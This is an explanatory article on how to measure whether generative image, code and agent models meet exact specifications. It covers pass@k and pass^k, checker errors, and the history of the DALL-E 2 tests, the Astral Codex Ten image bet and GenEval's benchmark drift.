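# Do generative models meet exact specifications, or only produce plausible outputs?

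## What a specification is and how success over repeated trials is measured

A generative model is a computer program that learns from many examples and then produces new material of the same kind, such as text, pictures, video, program code or mathematical proofs. Most people use these models as chatbots and image generators. Companies also run them as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by operating other software. Users usually want something in particular, and a specification is the full set of requirements an output must meet to count as what they asked for.

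In 2022, testers asked OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 for "a pear cut into seven pieces arranged in a ring". The request contains at least four requirements that a viewer can check separately: the fruit is a pear, it has been cut, there are seven pieces, and the pieces form a ring. An attractive photograph of six pear slices in a circle would be a plausible output, because most viewers who glanced at it would accept it. It would still be wrong because it has six pieces, and a correct output has to meet all four requirements.

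A model that draws seven pieces once may not do so again, because generative models pick their outputs partly at random and the same prompt can produce a different picture each time. A reliable system meets the specification repeatedly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the word more broadly, to include whether an agent takes similar steps and runs up similar costs each time, but for the pear only the outcome matters.

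### Why plausible outputs come more easily than correct ones

A language model first learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in existing text. Its training loss is an average, over all tokens, of how improbable the model rated the actual next token. Suppose a 200-token program works only if one comparison sign is correct. A model that predicts the other 199 tokens well and that sign badly has a low loss, but it will tend to write programs that look fine and fail. Many image generators learn to remove artificial noise from pictures. Their loss is an average error over the whole image, and a seventh slice of pear takes up only a small patch of it. Neither loss has a separate term for whether the program works or the number of slices is right.

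Resemblance is compatible with correctness. A model that matched its data perfectly, captions included, would draw seven pieces about as often as pictures captioned "seven pieces" really show seven. But training puts only weak pressure on the detail that decides whether an output is correct, compared with the pressure on everything else.

Scores that measure resemblance have the same weakness. BLEU, long a standard score for machine translation, counts how many short word sequences an output shares with a reference answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) computed BLEU scores for programs by Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Scores for programs that passed their tests overlapped heavily with scores for those that failed, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. A correct program can also score low because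 it looks nothing like the reference solution, so the researchers judged programs by running them.

Translation offers examples that involve no programming. *Operationalizing Specifications, In Addition to Test Sets for Evaluating Constrained Generative Models* (Raunak, Post and Menezes, 2022) shows Google's translator turning advice to stay 6 feet apart into German advice to stay 6 metres apart, and a price of £14 into 15 €. Either mistake barely changes a score based on shared words.

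Developers have since added a later training stage in which an automatic checker grades finished outputs and the model learns from the grades. The model can lose the whole reward for breaking one requirement. This changes things only for the requirements the checker covers.

### Checkers and their errors

A checker is the person or program that decides whether an output meets the specification, such as a person counting slices, a suite of software tests, or another model. It can pass a wrong output (a false accept) or fail a correct one (a false reject), so any measured success rate reflects both the system's errors and the checker's.

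False accepts often come from a checker that covers only part of the specification. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks*, Monks, Harper and colleagues (2026) use language models to turn sketches of systems such as call centres into simulation models. The conversion goes through a structured data file, which a program validates. The program can confirm that every field is present and that the probabilities of where a caller goes next sum to one. Monks and colleagues point out that a file can pass these checks and still describe a different call centre from the one in the sketch. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) acknowledge a similar gap in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents that checks the final database. An agent could pass after issuing a return that the customer never confirmed.

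A checker can also flag so many sound outputs that its verdicts carry little information. In *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) had one language model write constitutive models, which predict how a material such as rubber or skin responds to deformation, and a second language model inspect each one against nine physical constraints. A separate program then tested the constitutive models numerically at many sampled deformations. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in both roles, 95% of the constitutive models that the inspector approved passed the numerical tests, but so did 97% of a sample of those it had flagged as faulty, so nearly every flag was a false reject. The pass rate was 90% when the writer worked without an inspector, but with about 120 constitutive models per setup, the difference between 90% and 95% is roughly six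 models, which could be chance.

Tacke and colleagues explain that any violation the numerical program finds is a conclusive counterexample, but the program can miss violations between the points it samples. Their pass rates can therefore be too high but not too low. Software tests have the same property, as long as the tests themselves are correct.

Raunak and colleagues build a general argument on these difficulties. Specifications, in a definition they borrow from earlier work, are expressions of what the user intends a program to do, and they think evaluators should check outputs against specifications directly as well as scoring them on test sets. Their case against relying on average scores is that such scores fold fluency and accuracy into one number and have no special sensitivity to a serious error in a single output. By 2022 outputs had become fluent enough that this mattered. Their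 case against relying on a fixed set of test cases has several parts:

- One input can have many acceptable outputs, so a single stored answer is a poor standard.
- Errors in good systems are rare, and it takes vast amounts of input to bring them out.
- Errors depend on context, which a limited set of cases can't cover.
- The next version of the system makes different errors, so an old collection of hard cases goes stale.

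Their alternative is to write down one requirement, such as that units and currencies keep their meaning, and to build a detector that looks only for violations of it. Such a detector needs no reference translation, so it can run over any amount of text. They built seven for machine translation. The feet-and-metres error was rare, but they found errors of this sort across the leading systems of the time. For pictures, they suggest a program that recognises objects and compares them with the words of the request.

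They want a detector to be almost always right when it raises a flag, so they accept more false accepts in order to keep false rejects few. The number of flags therefore gives a floor for the failure rate, and a translation without flags may still be wrong in a way nobody thought to list. How much this matters depends on the request. Someone can write out nearly the whole specification of the pear picture, once they have decided whether a ring with a gap in it counts, but nobody can write out everything that makes a translation right. The phrase "In addition to test sets" in their title seems about the right strength for the claim.

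### pass@k and pass^k

With a checker in place, an evaluator can run the same task several times. The share of single attempts that succeed is the per-trial success rate. Two further measures describe what happens over k attempts:

- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks.
- pass^k (said "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks.

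Chen and colleagues adopted pass@k from earlier work on turning pseudocode into programs and developed the estimator that is now standard. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in τ-bench. At k = 1, both measures equal the per-trial success rate.

Running exactly k attempts and noting whether one succeeded gives a noisy answer. The better procedure is to make n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c successes, and ask what would have happened in every possible choice of k attempts out of the n. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a (zero when b is larger than a), the estimates for one task are

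$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{C(n-c,\,k)}{C(n,\,k)}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{C(c,\,k)}{C(n,\,k)}.$$

The first fraction is the share of sets of k attempts that contain only failures, and the second is the share that contain only successes. If a system succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts and k is 3, there are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to pick three attempts. Of these, C(4, 3) = 4 contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 4/120 = 0.967. Another C(6, 3) = 20 contain only successes, so pass^3 is 20/120 = 0.167. The benchmark's figure for each metric is the average over all its tasks.

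The shortcut of raising the observed success rate to the power k, instead of counting, overstates pass^k on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that this happens because the operation is convex. When k = 3, an observed rate that is too high raises the cube by more than a rate that is too low by the same amount reduces it. For a system whose true rate is 60%, with ten attempts per task, the shortcut gives 0.259 on average. The correct value is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, which the estimator above gives on average. Chen and colleagues show that the corresponding shortcut for pass@k is also biased.

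The two additional numbers are useful because systems with the same average can behave differently over repeated trials. For example, two systems might both succeed in 60% of attempts. System A always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, while System B has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt.

| | Per-trial success rate | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
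| System B | 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |

A user of A can learn which tasks to give it, and gains nothing by retrying the others. With B, a second try is often worthwhile if the user can tell a good result from a bad one, but B gets almost no task right eight times in a row.

Real systems fall between these extremes, and two with the same average can fall at very different points. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 office tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, succeeded in 57.37% of attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 58.31%. Their pass^20 scores were 17.60% and 46.89%, respectively. Astra is much closer to system A than Kimi-K3 is. Even Kimi-K3 is far from system B, because a uniform 57% chance on every task would give a pass^20 below two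 in 100,000.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general result behind this. When the attempts share some hidden condition, such as the difficulty of the task, pass^k is at least as large as the average success rate raised to the power k, and usually larger. By the same reasoning, pass@k is smaller than the average alone would suggest. A published average is therefore not enough to calculate either measure. An evaluator has to keep the results of the individual attempts, compute the measure for each task, and then average across tasks.

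The spread between the measures shows developers how consistently an agent succeeds, which the average doesn't. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports pass@3, pass@1 and pass^3 side by side, and scores fall by a factor of two to three from pass@3 to pass^3. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines individual tasks and separates those that an agent solves on every run from those it solves only on some.

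Milletarì and Kundu use the measures to look at training. They took a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, an open-weight model from China, before and after a round of training on the verdicts of the office-task checker. According to Li and colleagues, this training raised the per-trial success rate from 51.70% to 60.78%. At pass@5 the difference between the two versions was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 they were almost indistinguishable. That fits the reading that training made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve sometimes, without adding many new ones. (The untrained model already had a pass@20 of 89.35%, though, so there wasn't much room for new ones to show up.)

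A high pass@k doesn't show that a model is dependable, though it is sometimes quoted as if it did. *MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) follows models through early training and finds that a score from one output per problem depends too much on luck. It uses pass@16 instead because that better reflects a model's "latent potential". Potential is reasonable to measure in a half-trained model, but a customer waiting for a refund needs the model to get that one request right.

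### How requirements compound

Small error rates compound across the requirements within a single request, as well as across repeated trials. Suppose a request contains ten requirements, and a system meets each of them 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of meeting all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. For the same outputs, an evaluator who gives credit for each requirement met will report a partial score of 95%, while one who counts only outputs that meet every requirement will report a strict score of 60%. If the user needs four such outputs in a row, the chance of meeting all 40 requirements is about 13%.

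Independence is an assumption, and the strict score depends on it. The strict score could be as high as 95% if every bad output fails all ten requirements, but it drops to 50% if no output fails more than one. The partial score is 95% in all of these cases, so the only way to find the strict score is to count the outputs that meet every requirement.

A partial score is mostly useful for telling weak systems apart. Chen and colleagues note that in the early days of code generation, the paper introducing APPS, a large collection of programming problems, reported the share of tests passed alongside the share of problems fully solved, because systems fully solved almost no problems and the strict scores were too low to compare. Chen and colleagues left the share of tests passed out of their own results. For most practical purposes, a program that passes nine tests in ten doesn't work. Li and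 colleagues also grade their office tasks strictly. Each check returns 1 or 0, and the score for an attempt is the product of all the checks, so an agent that makes the right refund but also alters another customer's record gets zero.

### What a few trials can show

Ten successes in ten tries look convincing. Let f be the true failure rate, and assume that attempts are independent. The chance of a clean run of ten is then (1 − f) to the tenth power, and this stays above 5% until f reaches about 26%. So at the usual 95% confidence, ten out of ten is still compatible with a system that fails one time in four. The limit falls slowly as the run gets longer, roughly as 3 divided by the number of tries:

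- 30 clean tries leave room for a failure rate of about 10%
- 100 leave room for about 3%
- about 300 are necessary to rule out a failure rate of 1%

And a single failure along the way pushes the number up further.

Standard software can hide the uncertainty in a success rate, because the usual formula gives an uncertainty of exactly zero when every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. Milletarì and Kundu warn that this zero doesn't mean the true rate is 100% or 0%.

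They also show that attempts and tasks are different currencies. If M is the number of tasks and N the number of attempts at each, the variance of the average success rate is

$$\frac{\tau^2 + s^2/N}{M},$$

where τ² measures how much the true success rate differs from task to task, and s² is the average variance of a single attempt at a given task. More attempts shrink the second term only. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 results as 400 independent tasks gave 2.5 points, about a third of that. Somebody who only cares about those 20 tasks can ignore τ², and repeated attempts will pin down the answer as closely as they like. But people mostly read benchmark scores as predictions about other tasks, and for that the number of tasks is what counts. No amount of repetition repairs an unrepresentative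 choice of them, either.

A single success out of an unknown number of tries is the weakest evidence, because it shows only that the system can produce a correct output, which is sometimes a new finding. A system that is right 1% of the time has a 95% chance of producing at least one correct output in 300 tries. If its maker shows only that output, the audience can't distinguish the system from one that is right 99% of the time. Cherry-picking can also mislead in the other direction, since a critic who shows only the worst of 300 outputs can make a very good system look hopeless. Stating the number of attempts remedies both problems.

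### When one success is enough

Pass@k is the right measure, and a low per-trial success rate does no harm, when a checker can pick out the good output with little effort and failed attempts waste little. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions. It solved 37.7% of 164 small programming problems with one attempt each. When it wrote 100 programs per problem and the problem's own tests were used to choose among them, it solved 77.5%. Without tests, it solved 44.5% when the program chosen was the one to which it assigned the highest average probability per token. So most of the gain from the extra 99 attempts came from the checker.

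Picking from many attempts also makes the checker's false accepts more dangerous. If a system gets a hard task right once in 100 attempts, and the checker passes every right output and only 2% of the wrong ones, then the checker will pass about one right output and two wrong ones, so about two thirds of what it passes is wrong. On an easier task, where half the attempts are right, about 98% of the outputs passed by the same checker would be right.

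Some work doesn't allow a second attempt. A refund sent to the wrong customer is still an error even if the agent would have chosen the right one on its next try. Milletarì and Kundu add that for long tasks each retry can take a lot of time and computation. In these settings, the per-trial success rate and pass^k are the appropriate measures.

The choice of measure can also affect how people set up the system. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100 in one of their mid-sized models. More varied outputs make it likelier that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds, but they lower the success rate of a single attempt. A pass@1 score and a pass@100 score measured at different temperatures therefore describe, in effect, two different systems.

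Tacke and colleagues provide a decent example of reporting. Their plots of predicted against measured stress show the most accurate model out of ten runs, among those that also met the physical constraints. They state this and explain that the process is partly random, so they expect users to run it several times and keep the best result. That's a realistic picture of what ten runs will deliver, since a user can measure how well each candidate fits the data and can run the numerical tests. They also report the average and spread over all ten runs, using R², a measure of fit that reaches 1 for a perfect prediction. On rubber, almost every run scored near 1, apart from one at 0.66 in one of the setups. On pig skin, the hardest material, an older Kimi model working without an inspector averaged 0.59 with a standard deviation of 0.47. A plot of the best run from that setup would have given readers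 very little idea of what the next run would produce.

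## The DALL-E 2 tests and the three-year bet on image prompts

The pear prompt comes from *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, 2022), which reports tests run in the spring of 2022, soon after the model's release. The researchers tried fourteen prompts in areas where they expected trouble, such as counting, negation and the relative positions of objects. They generated the default ten images per prompt and noted what the images got right and wrong. At least one image met the whole request on 5 of the 14 prompts, a pass@10 of about 36%. No prompt had all ten images meet the whole request, so pass^10 was zero.

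All ten images for the pear prompt showed pieces of pear, and eight arranged them in a ring. Only one had seven pieces, and the researchers thought these couldn't all have come from a single pear. Another showed a single pear, but in eight pieces. So whether DALL-E 2 ever met this specification depends on whether "a pear" means exactly one. The paper doesn't list the five successful prompts behind its headline figure, but its notes describe three clear successes and three arguable ones, so two of the five presumably also depend on a generous reading.

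Another prompt described a red ball on a blue pyramid, with the pyramid behind a car and the car above a toaster. DALL-E 2 failed all ten times. Marcus and colleagues found that it almost always included every object when a prompt named only two or three, and usually showed a requested feature somewhere in the picture, though sometimes on the wrong object. It had much more trouble with relations between objects. Researchers call the missing ability compositionality, which means working out a whole from its parts and how they fit together.

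Swimmer963 (2022), a user who spent dozens of hours with the system, saw the same pattern. *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do* reports that a request for a dress made of Kermit toys kept producing a Kermit toy in a dress. When a scene had two characters, DALL-E 2 seemed to assign their traits almost at random. A commenter there blamed CLIP, the component that turned a caption into a list of numbers to guide the drawing. CLIP had learned by matching captions to pictures. Its training data rarely included two pictures with the same objects in different positions, so it could match well while hardly recording which object was on top. The list also had a fixed length, however many details the caption contained. The commenter expected that replacing CLIP with a larger language model would fix much of this.

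The most informative test of reliability used a prompt describing a couple in evening dress, caught in heavy rain without umbrellas. Six of the ten images were right. Two included an umbrella, one seemed to be set indoors, and in another the rain may have stopped. OpenAI's rules barred publishing photographic images of people who might be recognisable, so Marcus and colleagues ran the prompt again as an oil painting and got five right. A third run, with almost the same wording, got two. In total, 13 of the 30 images were right, and the variation between runs is about what chance would produce. At that 43% success rate, more than 99% of ten-image sets would contain at least one correct image, but only about one set in 4,000 would be entirely correct.

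Which of those two numbers matters depends on the use, as the researchers say. The best of ten or a hundred images is a reasonable measure for an artist who wants candidates to choose from or edit. The researchers want a much higher standard for AI that people would trust in safety-critical work.

### Five prompts, three years

That June, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a reader called Vitor that ordinary progress would fix these failures. Alexander thought a slightly better language model would solve most of them. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* quotes Vitor's view that the failures came from the lack of an internal model of the world. Vitor thought a true solution would be "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI.

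They staked $100 on five scenes:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- in digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- in pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

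On 1 June 2025 they would run each prompt ten times on the best image model available, which Alexander could choose. He would win if, for at least three prompts, one or more of the ten images matched the prompt in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle disagreements. The bet made both sides state their intuitions as predictions that could turn out false. Vitor later explained, in a comment on Marcus's blog, that nobody meant it to settle the question scientifically.

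Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) gives the history, which needed several rounds of judging:

| Date | Model | Judge | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen again | Surge AI's raters | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI's raters | 2 of 5 |
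| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | Alexander, informally | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement | 5 of 5 |

The scores rose from 0 to 5 over three years, but not steadily, and some of the change depends on who was judging. In September 2022, Alexander and the raters scored the same model two prompts apart, which is as large as the gap between DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3.

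### What the raters disputed

Alexander declared victory after three months, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google didn't let Imagen draw people, so he replaced the humans with robots. He counted the cat, llama and farmer images as successes, but admitted that the farmer was a stretch because only a little hat identified the robot as one. He also argued, reasonably, that using robots had made the farmer harder to draw.

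Alexander withdrew his claim after readers objected and Surge AI, a company that employs people to rate AI outputs, asked ten raters to judge each image. The best cat image satisfied nine of them. They split five to five on the best llama image, because the round object near the tail might have been a globe, or might have been in the robot's hand. In another llama image, the bell sat on the animal's rump. None of the raters thought the robots with basketballs looked like farmers or stood in a cathedral, and most of the balls looked orange.

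Surge also showed people the images without the prompts and had them guess what the prompts were. In the sample of answers it published, nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox, and people placed the llama's bell around its neck or on its snout. Blind guessing is a useful check because a judge who has just read "a bell on its tail" will look for a bell. But it is too harsh to be the only check, because people leave things out when they describe a picture. For example, nobody mentioned that the robot was looking at the cat, even though the raters passed that prompt.

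The second round was closer. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Edwin Chen (2024) had five Surge raters judge ten images per prompt. DALL-E 3 got the cat right 9 times out of 10 and the farmer twice, but never got the other three. Midjourney failed on all 50 images. The dispute was over the fox. In one image it wore lipstick but floated beside the astronaut. In another the astronaut held it, but someone who described the picture without seeing the prompt took the red patch at its mouth for a cherry. A lenient judge would have passed either image, and Alexander would have won 17 months early. Forecasters had expected him to win early. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community estimate of 90% that some model would satisfy Chen in 2023.

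Some of these disputes come from the wording. In the factory prompt, either the man or the cat could be wearing the top hat, although most raters thought it was the cat. Real basketballs are orange, so an image can fail the "red basketball" prompt by showing a ball of the normal color. Even in the final round, Gwern accepted the ball as red only after allowing for a yellow tint over the whole picture. His decision didn't affect the result, since Alexander needed three successful prompts and had four without that one.

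### What the bet's rule measures

The bet required very little of any single image. Let p be the chance that one image is right, and assume that it's the same for all five prompts and that images succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one of ten is right is

$$q = 1 - (1-p)^{10},$$

and the chance of winning at least three of the five prompts is

$$10q^3(1-q)^2 + 5q^4(1-q) + q^5.$$

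| Chance that one image is right | Chance of passing a prompt | Chance of winning the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 5% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

A model that gets 20% of its images right is almost sure to win the bet, and one that gets about 7% right has an even chance. If the rule had allowed one image per prompt instead of ten, the model at 20% would have won only about 6% of the time.

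The same table shows why a loose reading helps the model so much. If a model never draws any of the scenes correctly, but the judge wrongly accepts one bad image in twenty, the model has an effective success rate of 5% and wins the bet 32% of the time. If the judge accepts one bad image in ten, the model wins 77% of the time. It wins this often because ten images per prompt give the judge fifty chances to accept a bad image.

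A model can also produce a correct image by chance. Suppose it puts the lipstick on either the fox or the astronaut at random. It will get that detail right half the time, and at least one of ten images will almost certainly have it right. The rule can't distinguish this model from one that follows the sentence.

DALL-E 3's results show how much the assumption of equal chances matters. The model got 11 of 50 images right, or 22%. At that rate on every prompt, it would have won more than 99% of the time, but it lost because nine of the 11 successes were on the cat prompt. The rule is lenient about how often a model succeeds on a prompt but somewhat stricter about how many prompts it can manage at all.

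Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, attacked the first victory claim on several of these grounds. He pointed out that no school pupil gets ten tries at every exam question, and that five questions are very few. He also objected that Alexander had tried several models and announced the best result. This is a serious statistical problem, because Alexander had results for four models, and if each had a true rate of 5%, the chance that at least one would win is about 79%. The terms let him pick the model, so he wasn't cheating, but a win on those terms is weaker evidence about the model that came first. Alexander accepted that Marcus had made useful points about how sure anyone should be after five examples.

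The final result was much stronger than the rule required. According to Astral Codex Ten, GPT-4o produced all five winning images on the first try. If nobody discarded an earlier batch, its average success rate on these prompts is unlikely to be below about 55% (at 95% confidence). With ten tries per prompt, five out of five would only have made rates below about 8% unlikely. Alexander concluded that the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which had got some scenes right by coincidence, and these figures support his conclusion.

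### Public prompts and prompts picked to fail

Marcus conceded the bet but disputed what it proved. Alexander had described it as a bet that AI would "master image compositionality". In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus replied that success on some prompts isn't mastery, and that these prompts had been public for three years. Public prompts can end up in a model's training data, and a company can also make extra training pictures for a known failure. A model can then pass a test because it was trained on the questions, a problem called contamination.

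Marcus supported this with new prompts, one of which described five characters in order on a stage: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a bear with three heads, a child holding a donkey and a doctor holding a bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first image, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

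If contamination explained the win, GPT-4o should have done badly on fresh prompts of about the same difficulty. The evidence mostly suggests that it didn't. Marcus himself reports that it correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. That prompt has much the same structure as the bet's prompts, but memory of their five scenes wouldn't be enough to produce the image. In the comments published by Astral Codex Ten, a reader changed the colours and shapes in an old prompt about stacked blocks, and swapped the astronaut in "horse rides astronaut" for a cowboy. ChatGPT managed both. It made many errors when asked to draw a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch that shows 3:20. These are single images, so training on the public prompts may still have helped a bit.

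Davis (2025), Marcus's co-author on the 2022 paper, ran a more systematic check in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*. He repeated 17 prompts that he had tried on ChatGPT in November 2024, including a rabbit with four ears and a violin without a bridge. He allowed three tries at each and described the fault after each failure. ChatGPT had failed on 11 of the 17, and in July 2025 GPT-4o failed on 4. Because the list was fixed, he couldn't pick hits or misses afterwards. However, the old prompts were public, and GPT-4o failed the one he added, a bicycle with both pedals visible.

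One of the four failures is also debatable. Davis asked for a coffee cup with many holes and rejected the images because the coffee would run out, but the prompt never said the cup had to hold coffee. Judges can depart from a specification by adding requirements as well as by dropping them.

Choosing prompts because they fail is also a form of selection. Marcus says he found half a dozen failures in less than an hour, but he doesn't count the prompts that worked, so his examples give no failure rate. Four failures in a row on one prompt are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are compatible with a success rate of up to about 53%. A prompt with a 20% success rate would fail four times in a row 41% of the time, yet it would have an 89% chance of passing under the bet's rule. So Marcus could count the stage prompt as a failure and Alexander could count it as a success, even if they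 agreed about the model.

Hand-picked failures can refute a general claim. If "mastery" means that a competent user can write any reasonable prompt and expect the right picture, a few clear counterexamples disprove it, however Marcus found them. Alexander supplied one himself. He asked GPT-4o for a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key, and the model didn't get it quite right. He compares the model to a person who has heard a long request once and has to keep it all in mind. He expected the problem to go away once models could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and carry on.

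That is still a forecast, but so is the claim that the limit is built in. The record up to 2025 supports Alexander on the direction of progress and Marcus on how far a win on five prompts generalises. In *Horse rides astronaut* (2022), Marcus discussed a Google scientist who got Imagen to draw a horse riding an astronaut by wording the prompt in just the right way. He distinguished between proving that the picture was possible and showing that a user could rely on the system to understand the request as first written.

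### Later models on similar prompts

A horse riding an astronaut has since become a standard test. Marcus reported in *Image generation* that Google's Imagen 4 failed all four tries in June 2025. That December, The Decoder's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT image model matches Google's Nano Banana Pro* reported that both models in its title could draw it, in a scene that also included a monkey with a pink banana sitting on a tiger. The older GPT-4o image model, which had won the bet, failed with the same prompt. The Decoder's prompt helped by stating several times which of the two was the rider. The Decoder also claimed that models have definitely never seen such a picture in training, which is hard to accept because critics had been passing the example around since 2022.

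By April 2026 people were combining the old tests. Willison (2026) shows a picture by OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. The model got the order right but added a road sign nobody had requested, with the words "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". The prompt didn't cover extras, so whether the sign breaks the specification depends on whether the user minds them.

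The same model still failed on other prompts. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher wanted a spider without its left front leg. Earlier systems had kept drawing eight legs. This one left out the wrong leg, and after attempts to correct it, drew a spider with five legs and a piece of another floating nearby. Someone more skilled with these tools then got the right spider after a few attempts.

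In *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, Marcus returned to bicycles and asked for a tall tandem with a rack and panniers, a new prompt meant to avoid anything in the training data. The result had a gear mechanism inside the back wheel and a second handlebar shaped like a saddle. Marcus admits that the average person couldn't draw this correctly either. This kind of test is harder than the bet's because most of the requirements are unstated. The bicycle in the picture has to be one that would work, and a judge needs to know about bicycles to tell whether it would.

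Newer models still miss simple, explicit requirements. Linearity's *GPT Image 2.6 vs Seedream 5.5 vs Nano Banana* (2026) ran four prompts through five image models in December 2026 and published the first image each time. One prompt was for a festival poster with two exact lines of text. Two models spelled every character correctly, and the other three left out the text. Linearity sells design software in which users type the text themselves, so it has a reason to publicise these failures. It warns that one run is only a snapshot, and says that one of the three had rendered poster text correctly on other prompts.

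A short run of successes can mislead, as tests of advertising images show. Triple Whale's *Sixty Ads, Five Models* withdrew an earlier claim that image models had solved text rendering. The company had based that claim on ten images without a spelling error. In a later set of sixty, eight had faulty text. If the failure rate had been 8 in 60 all along, ten clean images in a row would happen about 24% of the time.

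## Image benchmarks that count every requirement

Five prompts and a panel of raters were enough to settle a bet, but a developer comparing twenty image models on hundreds of prompts needs an automated checker. Researchers published two influential designs for one in 2023.

TIFA is one benchmark that checks each requirement in a prompt separately. A language model splits the prompt into short questions, such as whether there is a ball and whether the ball is red, and a vision model answers them from the generated image. This works for almost any prompt, but the accuracy of every answer depends on the vision model.

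The other is *GenEval* (2023), which relies on narrower tools. It has 553 prompts built from templates, such as "a photo of three apples" or "a photo of a green tennis racket and a black dog". Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, describe how the checker works:

1. An object detector, trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called COCO, finds the objects and draws a box around each. This settles which objects are present and how many there are.
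2. For colour, a program blanks out the background inside the box, and CLIP, the model that matches captions to pictures, picks the colour.
3. For position, a program compares the coordinates of the boxes.

GenEval passes an image only if it meets the whole prompt. The method has known weaknesses. For example, a correct picture of a suitcase under a table will probably fail because the bounding boxes around the two objects overlap too much. At its release, GenEval agreed with human judges on 83% of images, and on 91% of those where the judges were unanimous, which was high enough for it to become a standard test.

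### How GenEval's checker fell behind

Scores on GenEval rose from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90 for recent models, according to Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*. By then the number mostly described the checker. Kamath and colleagues had people judge the images of eight models on all 553 prompts, with three annotators per image. Six of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Images passed by GenEval | Images passed by people |
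|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

People ranked Google's Gemini model first, but GenEval ranked it behind Qwen-Image and Bagel. GenEval rejected 24.6% of Gemini's images and people rejected only 6.9%, so at least 72% of those GenEval rejections were wrong. The checker's error for Gemini is therefore 17.7 points, while research papers often claim progress based on a gain of two or three points on this benchmark.

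Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. The detector and CLIP learned from older material, and they have become less reliable as the pictures have changed. I​mprovement in the models can explain part of the gap even without any such change. Suppose the checker always fails 12% of correct images and passes 12% of wrong ones. If a model gets a share p of its images right, people's score will exceed the checker's by

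$$0.12 \times (2p - 1).$$

The formula predicts gaps of about −2 points for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9 for Bagel and 10 for Qwen-Image, all within a point of the measured gaps. A better model produces more correct images that the checker can wrongly reject and fewer wrong ones that it can wrongly accept, so the gap widens even if the checker's error rates stay the same. The formula also predicts about 10 points for Gemini, but the measured gap is 17.7. The remaining 8 points or so look like drift in the stronger sense, where the error rates themselves change.

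Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) report similar evidence in *EPIC*. They built a system that generates and edits a picture until it passes a set of checks, and ran it on GenEval. They then gave the 227 images that failed GenEval to GPT-5.5, which judged 190 of them (83.7%) to be correct. For example, GenEval's detector had missed a backpack, and its colour check had classified a red apple as pink. GPT-5.5 judged all 16 of the failed images from prompts for two plain objects to be correct.

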